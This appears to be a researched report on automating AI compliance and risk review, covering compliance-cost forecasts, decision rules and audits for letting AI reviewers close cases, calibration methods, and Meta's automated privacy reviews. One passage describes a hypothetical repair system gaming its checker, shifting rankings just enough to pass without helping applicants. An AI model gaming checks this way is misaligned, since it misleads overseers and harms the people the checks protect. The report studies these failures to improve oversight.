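A company can fully automate checks against fixed rules, provided that a named person is responsible for each threshold and reruns the faulty test files whenever the rules change. It can automate test runs if people outside the product team choose the tests and the software records which version it tested. A language model can write drafts if every claim links to a record and the team remains responsible for the facts.

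Judging evidence is harder to delegate, because the only reliable check is for an expert to do the same work. The tool can do a first pass that shows the expert where the gaps are. Experts should also rate some files before they see the tool's ratings, which the experts in the ExploreGen test did not do. Under the AIReg-Bench instructions, experts were expected to spend about 20 minutes on an excerpt covering a single article, so checking 30 such judgements would take about ten hours.

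The tool can return files more freely than it accepts them, because a team can object to an unnecessary request, whereas a wrongly accepted file may never be checked again. But a tool that returned too many adequate files would drive teams back to unsanctioned AI, as the committees did at FinCo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 30 per cent of the excerpts lower than the experts did.

Fixed rules may be enough to review many low-risk deployments. If a meeting summariser runs on an approved model, stores its notes in an approved place and has a named owner, having a language model review its paperwork adds little. That review is more useful for medium-risk deployments, whose files contain explanations that fixed rules cannot assess.

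### How far compliance costs could fall

If these tasks become cheap, the case for regulating AI changes too, because compliance costs are a common objection to new rules. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make this argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, although one generally favours more AI regulation and the other less. Their paper is mainly a forecast. It cites vendors' claims, which they treat with some scepticism, and compliance staff's early reports of benefits, but it does not measure how well AI does the work.

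O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to automate many compliance tasks that people do on computers. These include technical tasks such as attacking a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), running safety evaluations, explaining how a model reaches its decisions, and parts of cybersecurity. AI could also do office work such as tracking changes in the law, turning them into company procedures, filing transparency reports, training employees and corresponding with regulators.

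They expect other costs to remain. AI agents cannot physically guard a data centre, and some red-teaming depends on human testers. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), no software can shorten the wait. A firm also loses whatever it could have earned by using its staff and money elsewhere.

The average US firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, according to a study cited in their paper. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the average firm's labour bill would fall by only that much. AI developers and banks may spend a far larger share, and faster approvals would bring further gains.

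In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, predicts that AI will cut costs much further, bringing them so close to zero that most regulations will impose no compliance burden at all. He reviews the AI Act's duties and argues that AI can wholly or partly automate every burdensome one, since they mostly involve reading, summarising and writing. He also cites a Hamburg court's view that a website's terms of service can count as "machine readable" because language models can understand them. The court was interpreting a copyright rule, so the case is evidence that judges may expect companies to use AI, but not that AI does such work accurately.

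O'Keefe and Frazier expect the costs that AI cannot remove to be larger than he does, and they think he largely ignores timing. A startup that has to comply in 2027 pays the full cost even if compliance becomes cheap in 2030.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ohm counts only compliance work, such as paperwork and due diligence, and excludes changes to the product itself. O'Keefe and Frazier include the cost of redesigning a product to meet a standard. If a test finds that the CV tool disadvantages older applicants, writing the report may cost almost nothing, but the bank still has to repair or replace the tool, an expense Ohm leaves out. He also concedes that AI cannot fully automate rules that require people to work together, such as a review by an oversight committee, and that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate. Both exceptions are common in model governance, so his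 prediction applies better to drafting a bank's files than to approving them.

### Rules that wait for the technology

To address the timing problem, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a regulation until AI can largely automate compliance with it. Their example is a law against exporting model weights without authorisation. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and could greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen.

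The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool could identify the models the law covers. The tool's false positive and false negative rates would each have to be 1 per cent or lower. The tool would also have to be available to all the firms concerned on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per model and produce a summary that a person could review. All these numbers are illustrative.

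A trigger is attractive because it caps the cost of compliance for every firm. Existing laws often apply only to models that took a lot of computing to train, which limits the burden to rich companies without reducing it. With a trigger, software developers would also know that a market for compliance tools is coming. Companies could use the same idea internally, for example by introducing a new check on low-risk deployments only once software can do it for a few pounds.

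The 1 per cent limit would be difficult to prove. As with high-risk deployments, it would take tests on about 300 dangerous models without a miss, and only a few may exist when the law is needed. The Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the law dormant. In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, O'Keefe and Frazier note that nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to decide, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the law for years. They also warn that somebody could misuse the tool to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

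Their most serious concern is that AI could gain dangerous abilities before the compliance tools are ready. They reply that AI too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, at least where the risk grows with general ability. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. AI agents could already attack another company's systems, while published tests of automated compliance still relied mostly on synthetic documents and a small number of AI systems.

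O'Keefe and Frazier would also reward firms that use approved compliance tools properly, for instance with fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law. A firm that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose these benefits. To enforce that condition, a regulator would need a way to verify what the firm told the tool, which would bring back some of the cost of review.

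### Inspectors and mechanics

Marino and Lane (2026), who both also worked on AIReg-Bench, propose automating repairs as well as reviews in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They argue that AI systems change too quickly for people to assess by hand, and they set out a research agenda for software that would keep an AI system within the law throughout its life. The paper does not present a working version of this software.

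The software would have two parts. The "Inspector" examines an AI system and reports any violation in enough detail for someone to fix it. The "Mechanic" makes the repair, for example by removing faulty data and retraining the model. The Inspector then checks the system again, and the cycle repeats until it finds no violations. If the Inspector keeps finding violations, the software might pause the system.

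Marino and Lane regard a false finding of compliance as especially serious, because the Mechanic then leaves a real fault unfixed. To avoid this, the Inspector needs complete and current information about the system, including its data, logs and intended use. Some of that information comes from outside suppliers, and verifying it without direct access to their data or models is still an unsolved problem. The bank with the CV tool has a simple version of this problem, because the supplier keeps the code and the bank has to rely on the supplier's account of how the tool was trained.

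The Mechanic adds a risk that ordinary review doesn't have. If it keeps changing the CV tool until the tool passes the Inspector's checks, it may settle on a change that passes without helping applicants. For example, if the Inspector checks only how many women reach the top 20, the Mechanic could move a few women from just outside the top 20 to just inside it, while recruiters continue to call only the first five. Marino and Lane recognise that an immature Inspector might approve poor repairs, and propose that an independent, proven Inspector or human experts judge the results.

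Marino and Lane also propose a benchmark of complete "snapshots" of AI systems, including their data, code, model weights, documentation and logs. This would be a much more realistic test than AIReg-Bench's excerpts, because an Inspector could compare the documentation with the system's actual behavior. Human experts would have to label each violation, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that compliance may have grey areas where no single label is right. The lawyers in AIReg-Bench already disagreed about excerpts that took about 20 minutes to assess, and a full snapshot would give them far more to disagree about.

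## When the tool may close a case without an expert

A company can decide which cases an AI reviewer may close alone by comparing the cost of an expert review with the loss that the review is expected to prevent.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a case is high-risk, L the loss if it is high-risk and nobody catches the problem, d the chance that an expert would catch it, and c the cost of the expert's review.

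If the tool closes the case, the expected loss is p × L. If an expert reviews it, the company pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because experts miss some problems. Closing the case is therefore cheaper when

p × L < c + p × (1 − d) × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L < c

The left-hand side is the average loss a review would prevent. If a review costs $2,000, experts catch 80 per cent of problems and a missed problem costs $2 million, then p must be below 0.125 per cent, or 1 in 800.

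Statisticians have used a similar rule, called Chow's rule, since 1970. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes it, a classifier declines to answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for declining, with the penalty for an error set at 1. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The estimated probability doesn't have to be exact, since 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision, but it must be on the correct side of the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong.

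L is usually the hardest number to estimate. It is an average, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million counts as $2 million. It should also include harm to people outside the company. A bank that counted only its own losses would set L too low for the CV-ranking tool, because rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

Under this rule, a company could also, perversely, justify more automatic approvals by letting its expert reviews get worse. If experts catch only 40 per cent of problems instead of 80, the limit on p doubles to 0.25 per cent. The company should therefore check d now and then, for example by giving reviewers a few files with known faults.

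### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical example of the rule, a company receives 1,000 cases, 50 of them high-risk. Its tool catches 90 per cent of the high-risk cases (45) and wrongly escalates 20 per cent of the other 950 (190). Experts therefore review 235 cases and the tool closes 765, including 5 false clearances. The costs and the experts' catch rate are the same as above.

Closing 765 cases without an expert saves $1.53 million in review costs. Experts would have caught four of the five false clearances on average, so the company also takes on an expected $8 million in avoidable losses. That is an average of $1.6 million per false clearance, which is more than the entire saving.

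A formula in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the same result from the rates alone. The share of high-risk cases among those that nobody reviews equals their share of all cases, times the fraction of them that the tool misses, divided by the fraction of all cases that go unreviewed. Here that is 0.05 × 0.1 ÷ 0.765, or 0.65 per cent, about five times the limit of 0.125 per cent. The company can't use the tool's 90 per cent catch rate alone to decide whether to close the cases.

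The tool would pay for itself if L were below $382,500. The next table shows how this break-even point changes with the catch rate, assuming the tool still wrongly escalates 20 per cent of the other cases.

| Catch rate | Expected false clearances | Saved in reviews | Avoidable loss if L is $2 million | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | $1.54 million | $16 million | $192,500 |
| 90% | 5 | $1.53 million | $8 million | $382,500 |
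| 95% | 2.5 | $1.53 million | $4 million | $762,500 |
| 98% | 1 | $1.52 million | $1.6 million | $1.90 million |
| 99% | 0.5 | $1.52 million | $0.8 million | $3.80 million |

If L is $2 million, the tool has to catch slightly more than 98 per cent of high-risk cases. If L is $100,000, the original tool is already good enough, because it saves $1.53 million and adds only $400,000 in expected losses. If L is $50,000, the company hardly needs a tool, because it could close all 1,000 cases unread and break even.

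The table overstates the advantage of the better tools, because a tool that catches more high-risk cases usually escalates more harmless ones too. If a tool had to escalate half of the harmless cases to catch 98 per cent of the high-risk ones, it would close only 476 cases, and the break-even L would fall from $1.90 million to $1.19 million.

The calculations so far assume that experts' catch rate stays the same when they have fewer cases. With no tool, they would catch 40 of the 50 high-risk cases. With the tool, they catch 36 of the 45 that reach them. One argument for automation is that it frees experts for riskier work. To offset the loss from the tool's false clearances, experts would have to use the time saved to raise their catch rate on those 45 cases from 80 to 89 per cent, which would bring the total back to 40. If they spend the hours this way, the company can't also count them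 as $1.53 million saved.

### Answering only when confident

Some of the 765 closed cases are more doubtful than others. Perhaps the tool's confidence was high for 665 of them, which include one false clearance, and low for the other 100, which include four. If L is $500,000, closing all 765 costs the company $470,000 more than it saves. Closing only the 665 and sending the other 100 to experts saves it a net $930,000. This approach is called selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case on.

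Selective prediction works only if the tool is right more often when it is more confident. The strictest version of this requirement is calibration, where the tool's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 1,000 cases a 1 per cent chance of being high-risk, about ten of them should be high-risk. To apply the limit of 0.125 per cent directly, the company would need a tool that can tell a risk of 1 in 800 from a risk of 1 in 100.

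A language model's stated confidence is far less precise than this. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of small models is near the maximum more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not their answers are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) improves calibration four- to sevenfold by reading a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steering its stated confidence to match. A company that rents a model through a supplier's website usually can't use this method.

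Purpose-built tools do better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial service that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation. On 4,850 public test items, such as choosing the better of two answers, JEV was right 55 per cent of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8 per cent when its confidence was at the maximum. Its confidence was therefore informative, but about 2 per cent of its most confident verdicts were still marked wrong. Some of those apparent errors came from faulty labels in the test data, and judging answers is a different task from judging risk, but 2 per cent is still far above 0.125 per cent.

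JEV did much worse on long answers that it had to judge without a reference text. It agreed with human labels 53.5 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, while its average confidence was 0.91. Two GPT models did about as badly. An AI reviewer is in a similar position when it reads a team's account of its own safeguards and has no logs or settings to check the account against.

A threshold that works on past cases can also fail on new ones. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), researchers chose thresholds meant to keep errors at or below 10 per cent and then froze them. When they required a tool to be confident about all five decisions in a case, it accepted only 11 new cases, with an error rate of 14.5 per cent. In one security incident, the tool rated the severity as 3 with 100 per cent confidence, but the reference answer was 4.

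A tool can also pass on too many cases, which is safe but saves almost no work. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the tool's confidence was so rarely high that it passed 92 to 100 per cent of items to a stronger model.

### The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*

A company can choose the confidence threshold by testing the tool on cases that people have already judged, rather than taking the tool's confidence at face value. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. The paper has a language model decide which of two AI-written answers people would prefer, which is a narrower problem than risk review. The user sets a target, such as 85 per cent agreement with people, and the method ensures with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, that the verdicts the model gives will meet it.

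The method first needs a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues prompt the model to imitate up to five human raters, giving it a few examples of earlier preferences each time, and average the results. If the imitated raters disagree, confidence is low. With GPT-4, this halved the calibration error compared with prompting the model to state its confidence.

The next step is to find the threshold, usually with 500 comparisons that people have labelled. The method starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the model disagrees with people on the cases it accepts. From this count, it estimates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. If this upper bound is within the limit, the method lowers the threshold a little and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. For example, if the limit is 10 per cent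 disagreement and the model accepts 100 cases, five disagreements pass but six do not, because with six the true rate could plausibly be above 10 per cent.

To save money, Jung and colleagues run several models in sequence. A small, cheap model judges each case first and passes it to a stronger one if its confidence is too low. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. "Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a case to a stronger model, but a company could send the cases without a verdict to experts.

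Researchers tested the system on real conversations with chatbots, using 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 85 per cent agreement. The system met the target in 91 per cent of the splits, consistent with its guarantee, and gave verdicts on 63 per cent of cases. GPT-4, the most expensive model, made fewer than a fifth of those verdicts. When GPT-4 instead answered whenever its confidence exceeded 0.85, it gave verdicts on 95 per cent of cases but met the target in only 0.1 per cent of the splits.

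These targets are far looser than the company in the example needs. With 500 labelled cases, the method could not certify an error rate below about 0.46 per cent, even if the tool accepted every case and made no mistakes. Certifying a limit of 0.125 per cent would require about 1,840 accepted cases with no mistakes.

Stricter error limits also mean the tool can decide fewer cases. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a later method that shows the model each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two verdicts. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker because it limits the error rate on average, not with a stated probability for each calibration set. On one benchmark with a 10 per cent limit, trusting the models' own confidence led to error rates of 18 to 25 per cent, while SCOPE kept the error rate just under 10 per cent and gave verdicts on 25 to 54 per cent of cases. With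 a 5 per cent limit, the smallest model gave verdicts on only 2 per cent of cases and the largest on 7 per cent.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the idea to checking facts. When a model's confidence in a factual answer is low, it searches the web, and if its confidence is still low, it flags the case for a person.

### Agreement is not safety

A guarantee that the tool will usually agree with experts can be useless for risk review, for the same reason that overall accuracy misleads. In the 1,000-case portfolio, a tool that called every deployment low-risk would meet a 90 per cent agreement target while clearing all 50 high-risk cases. The company should instead limit the share of closed cases that experts would rate high-risk.

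Even that limit applies to the average across closed cases, so the tool could stay within it while being right about 700 meeting summarisers and wrong about the few recruitment tools it closes.

The experts' ratings can be wrong too. Li and colleagues had a person re-examine 26 test items on which JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the official label, and in 24 of them the evidence didn't support the label. In a company, the expert and the review tool often read the same file. If the file doesn't mention that a CV tool's account can open payroll records, the expert and the review tool may agree on a risk rating that is too low.

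The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on somewhat different answers from another group, the system still met its targets in more than 90 per cent of the splits. That is encouraging, but the users' questions came from the same source throughout. A company's cases could change much more, for example when teams learn which wording gets a quick approval or start building agents that can send payments.

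Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past results alone cannot establish whether a tool may close a case without an expert. In Deng's example, a bank automatically approves some transactions and learns only later which were fraudulent. Everything the bank has observed so far is consistent with either none or all of today's approved transactions being fraudulent. To say anything about today's risk, the bank has to assume a limit on how fast risk can change.

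Deng makes such an allowance by adding a margin that grows with the age of the evidence. If a company wants an error rate below 1 per cent, assumes that the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, and has evidence that is six months old on average, then its audits must show a rate below 0.4 per cent. That takes about 750 error-free audits instead of 300. The company has to choose the monthly figure by judgement, because the audits themselves can't supply it.

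### Auditing closed cases

In an audit, experts review a random sample of the cases the tool has closed. If they audit 100 of the 765, the chance that the sample includes any of the five false clearances is about 50 per cent. Since experts miss a fifth of problems, the chance that they notice at least one is only about 42 per cent, so they would probably find nothing wrong with a tool that costs the company millions.

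As with tests on high-risk cases, about 300 audits without an error are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Concluding that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 audits without an error. If the audits find one error, the 1 per cent claim requires about 470 audits instead of 300.

If auditors are as thorough as ordinary reviewers, the share of audited cases in which they find a problem is an estimate of p × d. The company can use that share directly in the decision rule without measuring d separately. If a review costs $2,000, 300 audits that find no problems justify closing cases when L is below $200,000, and 3,000 such audits justify it when L is below $2 million.

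The larger sample would cost $6 million and require experts to review every case the tool closes in nearly four portfolios of this size. For a company of this size, audits alone can't justify automatic approval when a mistake would cost $2 million, but they can when a mistake would cost much less, as with most meeting summarisers.

A good tool can also fail a test that allows no errors. In the example, experts would find a problem in about 0.5 per cent of closed cases, which is below 1 per cent. But if the company spread 300 audits over several such portfolios, it would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors. It should decide beforehand how many more audits to do after finding an error, or staff may be tempted to explain it away.

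Audits take up the expert time that automation is meant to save. Deng simulated his method on three sets of financial data. On one, it automated 81 per cent of decisions, yet reviewers still had to look at 43 per cent of all cases because they also audited many of the automated ones. But if the company audits too few cases, it waits a long time for enough evidence to automate anything.

Besides providing measurements, reviewing closed cases finds mistakes that the company can fix. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated such reviews for US food assistance payments. When the AI detected only 60 per cent of detectable errors, reviewing just the cases it flagged met the error target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised the number to 25.

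### Where to look harder

A company can find more errors with the same number of audits if it concentrates on cases where the tool's confidence was low. Of the 765 closed cases in the example, 100 were low-confidence and included four false clearances. The other 665 were high-confidence and included one. If experts audit 80 of the low-confidence cases and 20 of the high-confidence ones, the sample will almost certainly include a false clearance.

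The company then has to weight the errors it finds, or it will overestimate the error rate. Each error among the doubtful cases counts as 1.25 errors, because experts audited 80 out of 100. Each error among the confident cases counts as about 33, because they audited only 20 out of 665. Those 20 audits will probably find no errors, and the company will learn little from them about the other 645 cases. If the tool's worst mistakes are ones it makes confidently, like the security incident above, a sample made up mostly of doubtful cases is likely to miss them.

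*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of sampling into a rule for adjusting the confidence threshold below which experts review every case. Experts also review a small random share of the cases above the threshold, for example 5 per cent. An error in one of these spot checks raises the threshold, so experts get more cases, while an error in a case below the threshold lowers it slightly. With 5 per cent spot checks and a goal that no more than 10 per cent of errors escape review, an error in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one in a case below it, because it suggests that many similar errors got through.

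The guarantee holds even if the cases change over time, unlike the one in *Trust or Escalate*. But it assumes that the expert is always right, and it is weak when errors are rare. With 5 per cent spot checks and 50 high-risk cases, the guaranteed figure could be off by more than 40 percentage points, so a 10 per cent limit might let half of the high-risk cases escape review. The company would need more than 2,000 high-risk cases to bring that margin down to one point. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all cases. With 1,000 cases, its margin would still exceed 2 percentage points, whereas the tool in the example makes false clearances in 0.5 per cent of all cases.

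### Letting the tool and the expert both decide

Before a company lets the tool close anything, it can run a trial in which the tool and an expert both decide every case and only the expert's decision counts. A trial on the 1,000 cases would save no money, since experts would still do $2 million worth of reviews, but the tool couldn't cause a false clearance. The company would also see both how often the tool wrongly clears a case and how often it escalates a harmless one. An audit of closed cases doesn't show the harmless cases that the tool escalates.

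The expert should decide before seeing the tool's answer. Otherwise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could make the tool look better than it is. When the expert and the tool disagree, a second expert should judge the case without knowing which answer came from the tool. The second expert should also judge some cases where the first expert and the tool agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

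A trial of this size leaves the catch rate very uncertain. The experts would recognise about 40 of the 50 high-risk cases, and the tool would probably catch about 36 of those, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 76 to 97 per cent. Closing cases pays only if L is below about $160,000 at the bottom of that range, or about $1.3 million at the top. The company could narrow the range by adding old cases with known outcomes, provided that they resemble the new ones.

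The trial can also supply the labelled cases for setting the confidence threshold. Li and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold from about 100 labelled cases. When they relied on the measured accuracy alone, the system had about a 45 per cent chance of being more than two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. Using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy instead reduced that chance to about 5 per cent. When they tried the cautious method on two new kinds of task, it matched GPT-6's accuracy, but JEV had to pass on 74 per cent of the cases.

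After the trial, the company should freeze the threshold and test it on cases that weren't used to choose it. The company can then let the tool close cases, starting with the deployments where a mistake would do the least harm, and keep auditing a random sample of the closed cases. If the supplier replaces the model behind the tool, the old results are for a different tool, so experts should decide every case again until a new trial is complete.

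## What Meta, banks and AI developers have automated

Meta is probably the best-known company to have automated much of its risk review. Outsiders know about this mainly from leaked documents and Meta's statements, which differ on how much the software decides. Meta reviews changes to all its products, including ones without AI, so its cases are more varied than a bank's chatbots and CV-ranking tools. But like a bank, it receives more submissions than its experts can review.

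### The plan NPR reported

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Until then, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, staff had checked whether changes could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content, and no update could go out to billions of users without their approval.

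Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the project's risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

Suppose an Instagram team wants to let teenagers share their location with friends. The team's answers mention location data and users under 18, so the system requires sharing to be off by default. The team builds the feature that way, confirms it has done so and launches it. No risk specialist has to see the feature before launch unless the team thinks it raises a new kind of risk.

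The documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in the sensitive areas of AI safety, risks to young people and "integrity", the company's term for matters such as violent content and falsehoods. One employee told NPR that the rollout had been speeding up through April and May. Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union, though that doesn't rule out using the same software there.

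Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. It does judge product teams on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He still saw room for some automation, as did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade. She thinks a company needs AI to be both fast and careful, provided that people check it. An anonymous former executive expected faster launches with less opposition to cause more harm. All three know how Meta works, but they were making predictions, and none cited a harmful product that the new process had let through.

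### Who makes an "instant decision"

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further in *Meta's risk evolution*, a conversation the IAPP published on 10 June 2025. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to the IAPP's news report.

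Sherman complained of "mischaracterizations" by NPR but confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said Meta had looked for decisions it could write down in advance and have a system apply. In his example, people write data deletion rules, and software applies them to a new product before a final human review. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person.

His account and NPR's can both be true. In the location example, people wrote the rule that sharing must be off by default, software matched the rule to the feature, and the product team declared that it had followed it. Meta can reasonably deny that an AI decided anything, even though the process involved no decision by an independent reviewer. In a bank's terms, the first line of defence has cleared its own work, while the second line has written the rules and may audit the result later. Sherman's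 denial is about whether people or AI are in control, while Krieger objects that the people in control work for the team that wants to launch.

Fixed rules are easy to test, but a language model that reads a team's free-text description can misunderstand it. If the team writes that friends can "find each other at events", the model has to work out that the feature uses location data before any rule about location can apply. It is unclear from Meta's statements how much of the matching relies on a language model.

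The term "low-risk" also doesn't settle the disagreement about sensitive areas. Sherman said that the process would initially cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, which overlaps with NPR's list. Meta may mean that it automates only simple decisions within those areas. For example, it might automate the review of a reworded help page for teenagers, which carries little risk, but not a decision to share their location, which carries a lot. In the leaked process, telling the two apart depends on the questionnaire and the product team's judgement.

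### How the account changed

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, described the company's automation more fully in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* in March 2026. Protti writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours collecting information and completing forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of this documentation and finds the requirements that apply. It also checks product proposals for problems, looks for gaps in code while engineers are still writing it, and suggests fixes for experts to review.

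He adds that "in most cases" AI does a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. Counting press reports of an internal memo in October 2025, there have been four accounts in under a year.

| Date | Source | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Internal documents seen by NPR | Lists risks and requirements at once, in most cases | The product team confirms that it has met them; specialists review new risks or requests for help |
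| June 2025 | Sherman, in the IAPP's report | Applies rules that people wrote in advance | Handle cases that the system flags or the rules don't cover |
| October 2025 | The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) | Reviews low-risk updates | Audit those updates later; review high or novel risks |
| March 2026 | Protti | Does a first pass in most cases | Double-check it; focus on new and high-impact cases |

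The October version comes closest to automatic approval, because people look at low-risk updates only afterwards. The March version could describe the same arrangement, if experts check a sample after launch, or a much more cautious one, if they check every case before launch. Protti writes that the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which fits sampling better.

Even checking every case might not take much work. Suppose Meta does 20,000 reviews a year, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", and a full-time expert works 1,700 hours a year. Three experts could check every case if each check took 15 minutes, but Meta would need about 118 if each took ten hours. "Double-checking" could mean either, and a 15-minute check would probably miss most of what a team left out of its questionnaire.

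### The order behind the reviews

An order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, prevents Meta from simply exempting small changes from privacy review. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019 the US government accused it of violating that settlement, and it paid $5 billion and accepted stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) put those terms into effect on 27 April 2020, with two commissioners dissenting.

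Meta must conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and must document how it decided to reduce the risks. According to an FTC fact sheet, the written reviews go to an outside assessor, to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and, on request, to the FTC. Zuckerberg must personally certify that Meta complies, at the risk of civil and criminal penalties.

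Meta owes the FTC a documented privacy review for even a small change, which helps explain why automation appeals to the company. It can't skip individual review for its simplest requests, as BCG's Self-Service lane allows, but software can produce a review in seconds. It is less clear whether an instant decision counts as the review the FTC had in mind. There is little precedent for how regulators view automated tools at companies under such orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025). Stacey Brandenburg of the law firm ZwillGen told the outlet that the legal duties would probably stay with the company rather than pass to the tool's vendor.

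The order also requires an outside assessor to examine Meta's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor may not base its conclusions on assertions by Facebook's management, according to JD Supra. It therefore could not rely on Protti's claim, in an October 2025 memo, that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". To test that claim, the assessor could compare a sample of automated reviews with the products Meta released.

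But the order is about users' information. It uses "integrity" to mean protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification, whereas Meta's integrity reviews deal with violent content and falsehoods. If an inadequate automated review let through a change that made violent videos more prominent, Meta might not have broken the order.

### What the older reviews missed

The manual process that Meta is replacing had flaws. The consultancy Protiviti, the outside assessor, examined the privacy programme from October 2020 to April 2021 and found that the foundations were in place but that substantial work remained. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause* relied on these findings to propose tougher terms. One would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. The public version of the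 order blacks out most of the assessor's detailed criticisms, including those of the privacy reviews.

Meta and the FTC still disagree over who may enforce and change the settlement. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a Commission decision on its authority to modify the order. A lawyer for Meta has since told a federal judge in Washington that the judge's court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

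A better review would have to find flaws like the one the FTC alleged in Facebook's Messenger Kids app. Facebook told parents that children using the app could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, a child on an Android device could start a group text chat by selecting several contacts at once, and the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to chat with each other, so some children ended up in chats with people their parents had not approved.

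These errors occurred before both the 2020 order and the automated reviews, so they don't support either side. But a questionnaire would probably not have caught them. A product team could have sincerely written that children can talk only to approved contacts, and that answer would have satisfied any sensible rule, as well as a human expert who read only the form. Finding the error required examining the code or trying out a group chat. Protti says AI now looks for gaps in the code, which could therefore matter more than the time it saves on forms, but he gives no figures for how many gaps it finds.

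Meta also enforces some privacy requirements directly in its software. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls at the point where software accesses data, meant to keep a requirement in force as the data moves between Meta's systems. Such a control can block a forbidden use of data even if the product team never mentioned it. It is a fixed rule that needs no AI judgement, but it would not help Meta decide whether to let teenagers share their location.

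### The job cuts

In October 2025 Meta cut staff in its risk organisation. The New York Times put the number at more than 100, according to The Week, and insiders said most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Business Insider had reported the cuts without a number, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). Those affected included product risk programme managers, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

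Protti attributed the cuts to automation, writing in the memo that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts of the memo mention automated processes but not AI. Ordinary software may have replaced some of the work. The company had also hired heavily in the early 2020s, so it might have cut jobs anyway.

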